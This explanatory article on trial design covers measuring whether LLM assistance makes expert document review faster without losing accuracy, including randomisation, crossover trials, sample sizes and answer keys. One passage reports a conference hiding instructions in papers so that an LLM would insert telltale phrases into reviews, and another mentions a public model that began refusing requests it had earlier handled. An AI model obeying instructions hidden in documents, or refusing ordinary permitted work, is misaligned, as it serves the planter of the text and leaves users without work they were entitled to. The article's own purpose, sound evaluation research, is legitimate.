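# Measuring whether AI assistance makes expert document work faster without making it less accurate

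## What is measured, and why time saved is not enough

In expert document work, a trained person reads documents and produces answers, decisions or texts that another expert could check. Examples include a court attorney comparing a claim with a statute and a doctor reading a patient's record. Many of these experts now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write. Employers buy these tools mostly to save time, but whether they are worth buying depends just as much on the accuracy of the answers. Researchers run controlled studies to measure speed and accuracy together.

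Reviewing debt collection cases in Los Angeles is a good example of expert document work. When a debt buyer sues someone who does not respond, it can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. A reviewer at the court must first check the file against more than a dozen legal requirements. One is that the debt buyer sued within four years of the last payment and supported the payment date with a sworn declaration. The average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, or less than five seconds a page.

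A reviewer working alone searches the file for every answer. The LLM tool that Worledge and colleagues built shows the reviewer a proposed answer to each question, a short explanation and the supporting quotes from the file. The reviewer still decides, but checking the proposed answers replaces much of the searching.

### Assistance and automation

In expert document work, LLM tools retrieve the passages that bear on a question, propose an answer, summarise a long record, or draft a text for a person to edit. These uses are all assistance, because a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. In automation, the output takes effect without that decision. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the economic difference with self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable.

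A model's score when it works alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it, so the two need separate measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial that gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access to the model helped the physicians so little.

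In practice, AI assistance can come close to automation even when a person is formally in charge. Most of the people with AI in Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment handed in the model's text with little or no editing, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting".

### Time saved, accuracy and quality

Time saved is the reduction in time per task, as a percentage of the time taken without assistance. In the court study, law students with the tool spent an average of 12.8 seconds less per requirement than students without it, a saving of 25.9%. That implies an average of about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and about 37 with it.

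Worledge and colleagues describe this time saving as "25.9% faster", a common but ambiguous phrase. Speed is work done per unit of time, so someone who needs 37 seconds instead of 49 gets through about 35% more requirements in an hour. If *s* is the fraction of time saved, speed rises by *s* / (1 − *s*). Halving the time therefore doubles the speed, a 100% rise. If a vendor promises a 50% rise in speed, that means saving a third of the time.

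Accuracy is the share of answers that match reference answers verified by experts. The same gain in accuracy can also look large or small depending on how it is reported. The students' accuracy rose from about 88% without the tool to about 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports this as a relative gain of 6.0%, which is the 5.3 points divided by the starting accuracy. The error rate fell from nearly 12% to about 6%, so the tool removed almost half of the errors. If the students had started at 50% accuracy, the same 5.3-point gain would have removed only about a tenth of their errors. Readers can calculate both the relative gain and the reduction in errors from the percentage-point gain and the unassisted accuracy.

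Much expert work has no single right answer. For such work, researchers use a quality score, a grade from experts who do not know which group produced the work. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what they would do next for patients in cases chosen because good doctors could disagree. For each case, five experts agreed on a list of reasonable points, and graders counted how many each physician made, without deducting for wrong statements. The researchers warn that the group with AI may have scored better partly by writing more.

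A quality score can also rise when correctness does not. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment on Alibaba's e-commerce platform, an AI assistant shortened customer service chats and raised customers' ratings, but the rate of customer retrials, the study's objective measure of quality, hardly changed. In the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI made consultants' recommendations on one task less accurate even though their work appeared better.

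### Four possible results

An AI tool can make work faster or slower and more or less accurate, which gives four possible combinations. The UK Department for Business and Trade (2025) found three of them in one small exercise, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*. It timed staff on short office tasks with and without Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5. The trial by Goh and colleagues found the fourth.

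| Result with AI | Task | Time with AI | Time without | Score with AI | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and better | Summarising reports (Department for Business and Trade) | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 out of 5 | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Faster and worse | Making slides (Department for Business and Trade) | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Slower and better | Planning patient care (Goh and colleagues) | 13:22 | 11:30 | 43.0% | 35.7% |
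| Slower and worse | Analysing data in Excel (Department for Business and Trade) | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 out of 5 | 2.7 out of 5 |

*Times are averages in minutes and seconds. The department's scores are for accuracy and those of Goh and colleagues for quality.*

The department's figures come from six Copilot users and five colleagues without it. The two groups may have differed in skill, so the figures illustrate possible outcomes but are weak evidence about Copilot's effect. The physicians' result is much more reliable.

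AI assistance is a gain if it makes work faster and better, and a loss if it makes work slower and worse. If it makes work faster but worse, or slower but better, someone must decide how many errors a saved minute is worth. A hospital might accept two extra minutes per case for better treatment plans, but a court with only four minutes per file might not have the time. Many studies find a clear change in speed or quality, but not both.

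Time alone cannot tell these cases apart. Copilot saved 70% of the time on summaries and 42% on slides, so both look like successes if only time is measured. A larger study does not remove this limitation. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) followed 7,137 workers in a six-month randomised experiment and used software logs to measure outcomes including how long they spent on email and how long documents took to complete. The logs did not record the content of the work, so the study could measure whether a document was finished sooner but not whether it was any good.

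People's own impressions are not a reliable substitute for measuring speed and quality. Staff diaries from the same Copilot pilot gave an estimated saving of 0.6 hours per data analysis task, after the evaluators adjusted for unused output and extra work the tool created. But in the timed exercise, Copilot users took over four minutes longer on data analysis than colleagues who didn't use it, and their work was worse.

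### Why speed normally costs accuracy

People working without any tool usually make more errors when they work faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this tradeoff in choices to 1911. The psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by the time taken, and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. The standard explanation is that a person gathers evidence piece by piece and answers once it reaches a threshold they treat as enough. With a low threshold, they answer quickly but on little evidence, so a few misleading pieces at the start cause a mistake more often.

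A toy model shows how this works. Suppose that each passage a reviewer reads points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that the reviewer stops when one answer is ahead by a set number of passages:

- With a lead of one, the reviewer reads a single passage and is right 70% of the time.
- With a lead of two, the reviewer reads 3.4 passages on average and is right 84% of the time.
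- With a lead of three, the reviewer reads 6.4 passages on average and is right 93% of the time.

The reviewer has the same ability in the first and last cases. Only the threshold has changed, which puts the reviewer at a different point on the trade-off.

Now suppose a tool finds more informative passages, each of which points to the right answer 80% of the time. A reviewer who still waits for a lead of two reads 2.9 passages on average, 15% fewer than without the tool, and is right more often, 94% of the time. But the reviewer may come to trust the same tool and stop after the first passage. That saves more time, with 71% fewer passages read than without the tool, but accuracy falls to 80%, which is lower than it was without the tool.

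Real files are messier than this, and much of the evidence for threshold models comes from simple choices that take about a second. But Heitz's warning still applies to anyone running a study. A group's average time and accuracy depend on both how hard the task is and how cautious people chose to be, and the averages alone don't separate the two. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* extends the point to individuals, arguing that neither speed nor accuracy directly measures a person's ability, because both also depend on how much speed that person gives up for accuracy.

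Measuring accuracy alone is a mistake too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that earlier comparisons of ways to present AI advice measured only accuracy. Its experiments also measured time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start were significantly faster than people who saw it only after considering the question themselves. In some conditions they were also just as accurate, so accuracy scores alone would have shown no difference between the two groups.

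### What random assignment adds

The simplest way to test a tool is to time staff before and after they get it, but this also captures any speedup that would have happened without the tool. Suppose reviewers take 10 minutes per file in March without a tool and 8 minutes in April with one, a drop of 20%. Suppose also that colleagues who never received the tool went from 10 minutes to 8.5 over the same period, because everyone had become used to a new form. Then the tool saved half a minute out of 8.5, or about 6%.

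Improvement from practice is easy to find. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students inspect two software specifications for faults such as vague wording and contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one with ChatGPT and one without, and half used ChatGPT first. Students generally did better the second time, with or without it. If everyone had used ChatGPT second, some of the improvement from practice would have looked like an effect of the tool. Because the order varied, the researchers could separate the two effects. They found that ChatGPT made the students less accurate at finding faults and had no significant effect on their time.

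A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the tool or, as here, when they get it. Practice, enthusiasm and easy files are then spread evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, the remaining difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI.

Many workplace evaluations lack this protection. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, surveyed staff who had Copilot and a comparison group, and analysed the answers statistically. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported the headline results as 19 minutes saved per person per day, with 73% reporting better output. Statistical adjustment can allow for differences between the groups that the surveys recorded, but unrecorded differences will still distort the comparison. Workers' reports of better output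 also cannot replace checking the output itself.

### From graded quality to verified answers

The trials that made the subject prominent in 2023 mostly reported time and graded quality. Noy and Zhang had evaluators grade short professional texts, and Peng and colleagues timed 95 freelance programmers as they built a small web server. Two years later, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the field and described the standard outcome measures as completion time, quality as judged by independent evaluators, or both. Over 70% of the experiments they found used simple, well-defined tasks. Among the early exceptions, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants one task that had a correct recommendation, and Agarwal and colleagues tested radiologists on chest X-rays, though with an image classifier rather than an LLM.

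More recent trials often ask fixed questions about real or realistic documents. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians were timed as they answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with only the record and sometimes with an LLM's summary as well. Worledge and colleagues checked every answer about a court file against the majority judgment of three trained annotators. Broccia and colleagues planted many of the faults in their specifications, so they knew in advance what a perfect inspection would find. An answer key lets researchers count errors instead of asking graders for an impression, but it only works for questions that experts can settle beforehand. Legal drafting and decisions like those in the physicians' trial still need graders.

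## Setting up a fair comparison: tasks, participants and control group

Random assignment makes the assisted and unassisted groups alike on average, but researchers must still decide what work people do, who takes part and what the unassisted group may use. Each decision can create or hide an effect. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run "human uplift" studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. Some of the problems they faced, such as finding the right participants, are also familiar in medicine. A problem more specific to AI is that anyone in the control group can open a chatbot, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial can rarely get the drug for themselves.

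### Choosing the tasks

Most trials give everyone the same documents and questions. This makes the groups easy to compare and lets experts decide the correct answers in advance. But the tasks may stop resembling the job. If researchers cut a 55-page court file down to the three pages that matter, they remove the searching, which may be where a tool saves the most time.

Tasks can also be too easy. When unassisted people get nearly everything right, no tool can raise their accuracy by much. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment at the clothing company Gap Inc., 68% of the scores on one task were the maximum, so the scores could hardly separate good documents from better ones. A pilot with a few people from outside the study would show this problem in time to fix it.

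Some researchers avoid artificial tasks by letting people bring their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers listed the jobs they planned to do, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, repeated it with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. The missing jobs were probably those where AI helped most, so the measured time saving was probably too small. A lawyer who could choose which contracts to submit might also hold some back.

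A random sample of cases an office has already closed avoids both problems, as long as nobody gets a file they handled the first time.

### Choosing the participants

The ideal participants are the experts who would use the tool at work, but their time is expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students in a study of legal work because the budget could not cover practising lawyers. Students can stand in for lawyers only if the tool helps both about equally.

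Results from a trial with students may well not apply to senior professionals. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and those of more educated participants by 0.83. If that pattern holds among senior professionals, a trial with students will overstate what professionals would gain. But it may not hold. Cruces and colleagues also cite an experiment in Kenya in which an AI business adviser helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

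The experts who take part in a study may not be typical. METR's second experiment lost developers who refused to do half of their work without AI, and these were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

In a small trial, chance can put most of the skilled people in one group. To prevent this, researchers can measure skill and experience with AI beforehand and randomise within each level. With 20 junior and 20 senior lawyers, they would randomly choose ten of each to use the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for any trial with fewer than 500 people.

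### Training people and fixing the tool

People get better at using AI with practice, so the result depends on how much experience participants have at the time of the trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might do well with it after six months of learning. A trial without training therefore measures roughly the effect in the first week after an office buys the tool. Training brings the result closer to the long-run effect, but it can make the comparison unfair, because participants who practise with the tool on court files also learn about court files. If they practise for an hour, the unassisted group should spend an hour on the same files.

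The tool can change too. Another interviewee found that a public model had begun refusing requests that it had handled when the team was designing the study. If such a change reaches everyone at once while both groups are working, the comparison stays fair, although the result is an average over two versions. In a trial where people switch between conditions, an update between the two rounds is worse, because only those who use AI second get the new version. In Broccia and colleagues' study of software specifications, students used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, depending on their subscriptions and quotas, so the negative result applies to a mixture of models. Researchers can avoid these problems by using one fixed version for everyone and recording which one.

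### Randomising people or documents

Researchers can assign each person to work either with or without AI, or they can assign documents, so that each person handles some with AI and some without. Assigning people resembles what happens when an office adopts a tool, and nobody has to keep switching between the two ways of working. But people differ greatly in speed and skill, which makes the comparison noisy. Assigning documents removes most of that noise because each person's assisted work is compared with their own unassisted work. However, people may carry habits from their assisted documents to the others, or put less effort into the documents they have to do alone.

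In either design, colleagues in the same office may share prompts and tricks. Assigning whole teams, rather than individuals, to each condition prevents this, but the trial then needs many teams.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomised both papers and reviewers at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers worked either under a ban on LLMs or under a rule that let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text. To test whether the rule changed a paper's outcome, the researchers took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved a random tenth to the ban. To test whether it changed what reviewers wrote, they randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two rules and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers.

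The two methods mostly agreed. The rules made almost no difference to papers' scores, and reviews were slightly longer where the rule allowed LLMs. Senior reviewers rated the quality of reviews slightly higher under that rule in the first comparison, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but not in the second. These results are compatible because the second estimate was imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (from −0.11 to 0.10) includes 0.08.

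### Crossover trials and Latin squares

In a parallel-group trial, each person works either with the tool or without it. In a crossover trial, each person does both, in random order, so a naturally fast reader counts equally on both sides. Varying the order also lets researchers remove the effect of practice. Suppose a file takes 40 minutes without help, the tool saves 10 minutes, and practice takes 2 minutes off the second file. People who use the tool second will appear to save 12 minutes, and people who use it first will appear to save 8. Averaging the two groups' results gives the 10 minutes that the tool actually saves.

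| Order | First file | Second file | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, then AI | 40 minutes | 28 minutes | 12 minutes |
| AI, then unassisted | 30 minutes | 38 minutes | 8 minutes |

Practice increases the measured saving in one group and reduces it by the same amount in the other, so the average is the true 10 minutes. The method fails if the tool changes how people work afterwards, which is called a carry-over effect. For example, if the tool teaches people where to look in a file, those who start with it might need only 34 minutes for their unassisted file. Their apparent saving would then drop to 4 minutes, and the average would drop to 8.

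Researchers try to prevent carry-over with a washout, a gap between the two rounds. Broccia and colleagues left a week. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a gap of 28 days, and 17 of its 68 participants did not return for the second session. A test for carry-over among the remaining 51 found no evidence of it (p = 0.554, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large). That is mildly reassuring, but a test on 51 people can miss a moderate effect. A long gap also works better against carry-over from the details of a document, which people forget in a month, than from a skill, which they may well keep.

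With three or more conditions, researchers can rotate them in a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and column. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024) describes a planned trial with 153 law students in three groups of 51. They did six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool.

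| Assignments | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
| 2 and 5 | Vincent AI | No AI | o1-preview |
| 3 and 6 | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |

Every student works under each condition twice, and 51 students do each assignment under each condition, so an easy assignment or a strong group can't favour one tool. However, except at the very start, unassisted work always comes straight after work with o1-preview, so whatever students pick up from o1-preview carries over into their unassisted work. Adding three groups with the conditions in reverse order would balance this. Researchers have also used a Latin square in a study of policy interviews.

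### What the control group may use

The effect of AI assistance is always measured relative to how the control group works without it. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allowed the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it different software or access to human experts. *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial planned at Ghent University in which the control group may use neither AI nor any other outside tool. Office workers can normally look things up, so a comparison like this may overstate how much AI would add to their work.

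If the AI tool also gathers a scattered file into one window, any time saved may come from the new layout rather than the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. This isolates the effect of the AI, but the control group may then work in better conditions than the office normally offers.

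Control participants may use AI even when it is banned. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of responding reviewers who had been barred from using an LLM admitted using one, compared with 91.5% of those who had been allowed to. The difference in use was 69 percentage points, not 100. If using an LLM changed some outcome by 10 points for each user, the two groups would differ by only about 7 points. The true difference in use may have been smaller still, because Kim and colleagues did not survey reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the ban.

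Catching people who break a ban on AI is difficult. The conference hid instructions in the papers to make an LLM insert two telltale phrases into its output, but this exposed only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested locked-down laptops or an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Paying for good performance makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

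Removing control participants suspected of secretly using AI can undermine the randomisation. If those participants are mostly the ones who are struggling, removing them leaves an unusually strong control group. The researchers at Ghent will record when participants switch browser tabs or paste text, but their main analysis will be an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. They will report results without the suspected cheats only as a check, and they put 55% of participants in the control group to allow for losing some of them.

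Participants know which group they are in, because researchers can't hide a chatbot from the person using it. Those with AI may try harder because they expect it to help, and those without it may feel unfairly treated. Researchers can still hide each participant's group from the graders and from whoever analyses the data.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an LLM tool at the Colorado agency that decides unemployment claims. When a worker's and an employer's accounts of why a job ended are incomplete or conflict, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics to ask about and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Claims data could not leave the agency's secure system, so the researchers used Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model that could run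 there. They trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 46,000 examples based on the agency's past questionnaires.

Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers sampled 200 past claims in which the worker had quit, excluding any that the eight had originally handled. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator was randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, then switched every week. One adjudicator was promoted partway through, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

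Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared 1,598 pairs of questionnaires, each pair for the same claim, without knowing where each questionnaire came from. The pairs included the assisted and unassisted drafts, the model's unedited drafts, and the questionnaires the agency had originally sent for those claims.

Adjudicators took only 4 seconds less per draft on average with the tool (p = 0.8), and the reviewers had no clear preference between assisted and unassisted drafts (p = 0.37). Adjudicators said the tool helped them dispose of easy cases quickly, but on complex ones they spent the time it saved editing its draft. All eight called it useful, though only half thought it saved time.

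The same model looked good when compared with the historical questionnaires. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the historical ones in 31%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 90 comparisons (p = 0.1), but an agency that had tested the model only against its own archive might well have bought it. However, the reviewers also preferred the drafts that participants wrote without AI to the historical ones, by 56% to 26% (p = 0.001), which is at least as large an improvement on the archive.

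Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the unassisted adjudicators did so well:

- **Expertise.** The agency chose the eight participants, and they may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator in the archive.
- **Working conditions.** Participants had no backlog to clear, and the trial's interface showed them all the relevant information in one place.
- **The Hawthorne effect.** People may take more care when they know that researchers are studying them.

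The trial cannot separate these explanations, which have different consequences for the agency. If expertise is the reason, the tool might still help new staff. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unassisted drafts were worse than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by what they said about the tool after using it. If working conditions are the reason, the tool might help when claims pile up. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model would probably improve quality in practice, but their trial never compared assisted and unassisted adjudicators under ordinary pressure. The model was also so small that little can be inferred from the result about how a leading model of 2026 would perform.

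A historical baseline has the same weakness as timing staff before and after they get a tool. A concurrent baseline avoids this weakness by using people who do the same cases in the same conditions without the tool. Those conditions must also resemble real work. An agency with a backlog needs to know how the tool affects adjudicators who are short of time, and the best way to find out is to randomise during live work.

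### How many answers a trial needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 88% to 93%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84. The number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.05² ≈ 535.

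The terms in brackets measure how much individual answers vary when each is either right or wrong. The last term is the square of the difference researchers hope to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Now suppose that the tool also saves 25% of the time. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of time, because a few tasks take very long and because a percentage saving then becomes a fixed difference. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.6, the number of timed answers needed in each group is

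*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 0.6² / (ln 0.75)² ≈ 68.

Testing accuracy requires almost eight times as many answers as testing speed, because 5 points of accuracy are small compared with the variation between right and wrong answers, while a 25% time saving is large compared with the usual variation in time.

Both formulas assume that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, each person gives many answers, and a careful person is careful on most of them, so 20 answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from 20 people. If whole people are assigned to groups, researchers must multiply the number of answers by

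1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 to 1. With 20 answers each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The accuracy question then needs about 1,550 answers per group, or 78 people. Working speed is usually more consistent within a person, so suppose that ρ is 0.3 for time. The factor is then 6.7, and the time question needs about 460 answers per group, or 23 people. Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.1, the accuracy question needs at least 54 people per group, however many questions each of them answers.

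A crossover trial needs far fewer people, because each person's general level of care affects both conditions equally. If the tool helps everyone about equally and there is no carry-over, the factor becomes 1 − ρ. Measuring accuracy then takes about 480 answers per condition, which 25 people can supply by answering 20 questions with the tool and 20 without, whereas a parallel-group trial needs 156 people in total. Magesh and colleagues chose a crossover because their eight adjudicators differed too much from one another for a comparison between separate groups.

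The same arithmetic explains why small trials so often report a time saving but "no difference" in quality. A trial with 68 independent answers per group has an 80% chance of detecting the 25% time saving, but only about a 17% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy from 88% to 93%, even though that rise removes over 40% of the errors. If the tool instead lowered accuracy from 88% to 83%, the trial would fail to detect the fall nearly nine times out of ten.

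With 68 answers per group, the confidence interval around a difference in accuracy extends about 10 percentage points either way, so a result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a serious loss of accuracy. To show that AI assistance did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, researchers need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance.

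## Building the expert-verified answers

The sample-size formulas for accuracy assume the answer key is always right, but the people who write it make mistakes and disagree with one another. Errors in the key can make a real improvement look smaller or show an improvement where there was none.

### How experts settle an answer

Building a reference answer usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers write guidelines for answering each question, including the borderline cases.
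2. Two or more experts answer independently, without seeing each other's answers or the AI's.
3. Researchers measure how often the experts agree.
4. A rule fixed in advance settles the disagreements, for example a majority vote, a discussion or a senior expert's decision.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared LLMs with experts at reading 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer. The researchers wrote a long questionnaire and revised it after pilot sessions. Three experts from a pool of seven answered the specialist questions about each paper without seeing the LLMs' answers. The researchers relied on one trainee for simple facts, such as a paper's publication date.

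At least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice answers, but a majority is easy to get with three raters. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of them always agree, and with four options, three people guessing at random would produce a majority 62.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of raters, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers considered alpha too sensitive to single answers when there are only three raters, so they designed their own measures.

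When three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, as in the court study, a majority vote always produces an answer for the key, even if that answer is doubtful. Researchers can show how much doubtful answers affect the results by reporting the share of unanimous answers and repeating the analysis on those alone. Unanimous questions tend to be easier, though, so a tool that helps mainly with hard cases may look less useful in that analysis.

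### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

For two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two lawyers independently check whether 100 claims meet a legal requirement:

| | Lawyer B: met | Lawyer B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: met | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Lawyer A: not met | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 claims. But both answer "met" 86% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 76%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

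κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50.

If the lawyers had instead agreed on 44 claims that met the requirement and 44 that did not, their raw agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa is lower in the first case because both lawyers rejected only 8 of the 20 claims that at least one of them rejected. A court that wants to catch defective claims needs to know this, so a study should publish the whole table, or at least both raw agreement and kappa.

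Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale that *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and not everyone follows them. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of LLMs on appeal judgments, describes a kappa of 0.452 as "substantial". A high kappa also doesn't prove that the answers are right, because two lawyers who learned the same mistaken rule will agree on the same wrong answers.

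### Fixed keys, rubrics and preferences

The best way to score depends on how many good answers a task allows.

| Method | Suitable tasks | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | Finding facts and checking them against rules | Share of answers correct | Marks reasonable alternatives as wrong |
| Graded rubric | Memos, treatment plans and other work with several good answers | Points for each criterion | May reward writing more |
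| Blind side-by-side preference | Drafts whose quality is easier to recognise than to define | Share of pairs won | Does not show whether either draft is good enough |

Law examiners have long dealt with these problems. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes two rules of German exam law that also make sense in a trial of AI assistance. Examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer, and they must not penalise the same error twice. Suppose a reviewer misreads the date of a debtor's last payment and so gets the time limit for suing wrong. A fixed answer key with separate questions on the date and the time limit would count two errors, although the reviewer made only one mistake.

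Without a detailed rubric, graders give the same work widely different grades. Nagl describes a study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German exam scripts, using a model solution but no points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Rubrics generally bring graders closer together, especially when researchers write them for the specific task and train the graders. Some differences remain because some graders are stricter than others and people interpret the same criterion differently.

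Averaging several graders' scores also makes them more reliable. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. If *r* is one grader's reliability, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* graders as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With an *r* of 0.58, three graders reach 0.81, which is most of the gain from using 17. Each grader should also mark similar numbers of assisted and unassisted texts, so that a strict grader lowers both groups' scores equally.

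With side-by-side comparison, graders don't have to agree on a points scale. In one study Nagl cites, attorneys ranked answers written at three quality levels, and comparing answers in pairs recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did. But researchers won't know why graders preferred an answer unless the graders write an explanation. A group can also win most of its comparisons even when both texts are bad. The order in which graders see the texts also affects their preferences, so researchers need to randomise it.

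### What random errors in a key do

Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, that workers are right at rate *a*, and that the key is wrong at rate *e*, independently of the workers. A worker matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect worker would score only 92%. Workers who are really 85% accurate would appear to be 79.4% accurate, and workers who are really 90% accurate would appear to be 83.6% accurate, so a real gain of 5 points would look like 4.2. In general, an error rate of *e* in the key multiplies the difference by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.84 here.

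This loss makes the gain much harder to detect. By the usual formula, detecting the rise from 85% to 90% takes about 680 independent answers per group with a perfect key and about 1,340 with the imperfect one. Spending some of the budget on a better key may therefore improve the chance of detecting the gain more than recruiting more participants would.

If researchers know the key's error rate, *e*, they can estimate true accuracy by subtracting *e* from the observed agreement and dividing by 1 − 2*e*. With 79.4% agreement and an 8% error rate, this gives 0.714 / 0.84, or 85%. They can estimate *e* by having senior experts recheck a random sample of the key, including questions on which nobody disagreed. The correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision.

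### When the key shares the AI's errors

Random errors in the answer key make an AI tool look less useful than it is. Errors that the key shares with the AI make the tool look more useful than it is, because the assisted group's mistakes then count as correct answers.

Suppose again that the key is wrong on 8% of questions, but that the AI gives the same wrong answer on all of them. Both groups are really 85% accurate, so the tool has no effect on accuracy overall. The unassisted group makes its errors independently of the key and scores 79.4%, as before. On the questions where the key is wrong, the assisted group accepts the AI's answer three times out of four. Those wrong answers match the key, so the group scores 89%, and the tool appears to raise accuracy by almost 10 points.

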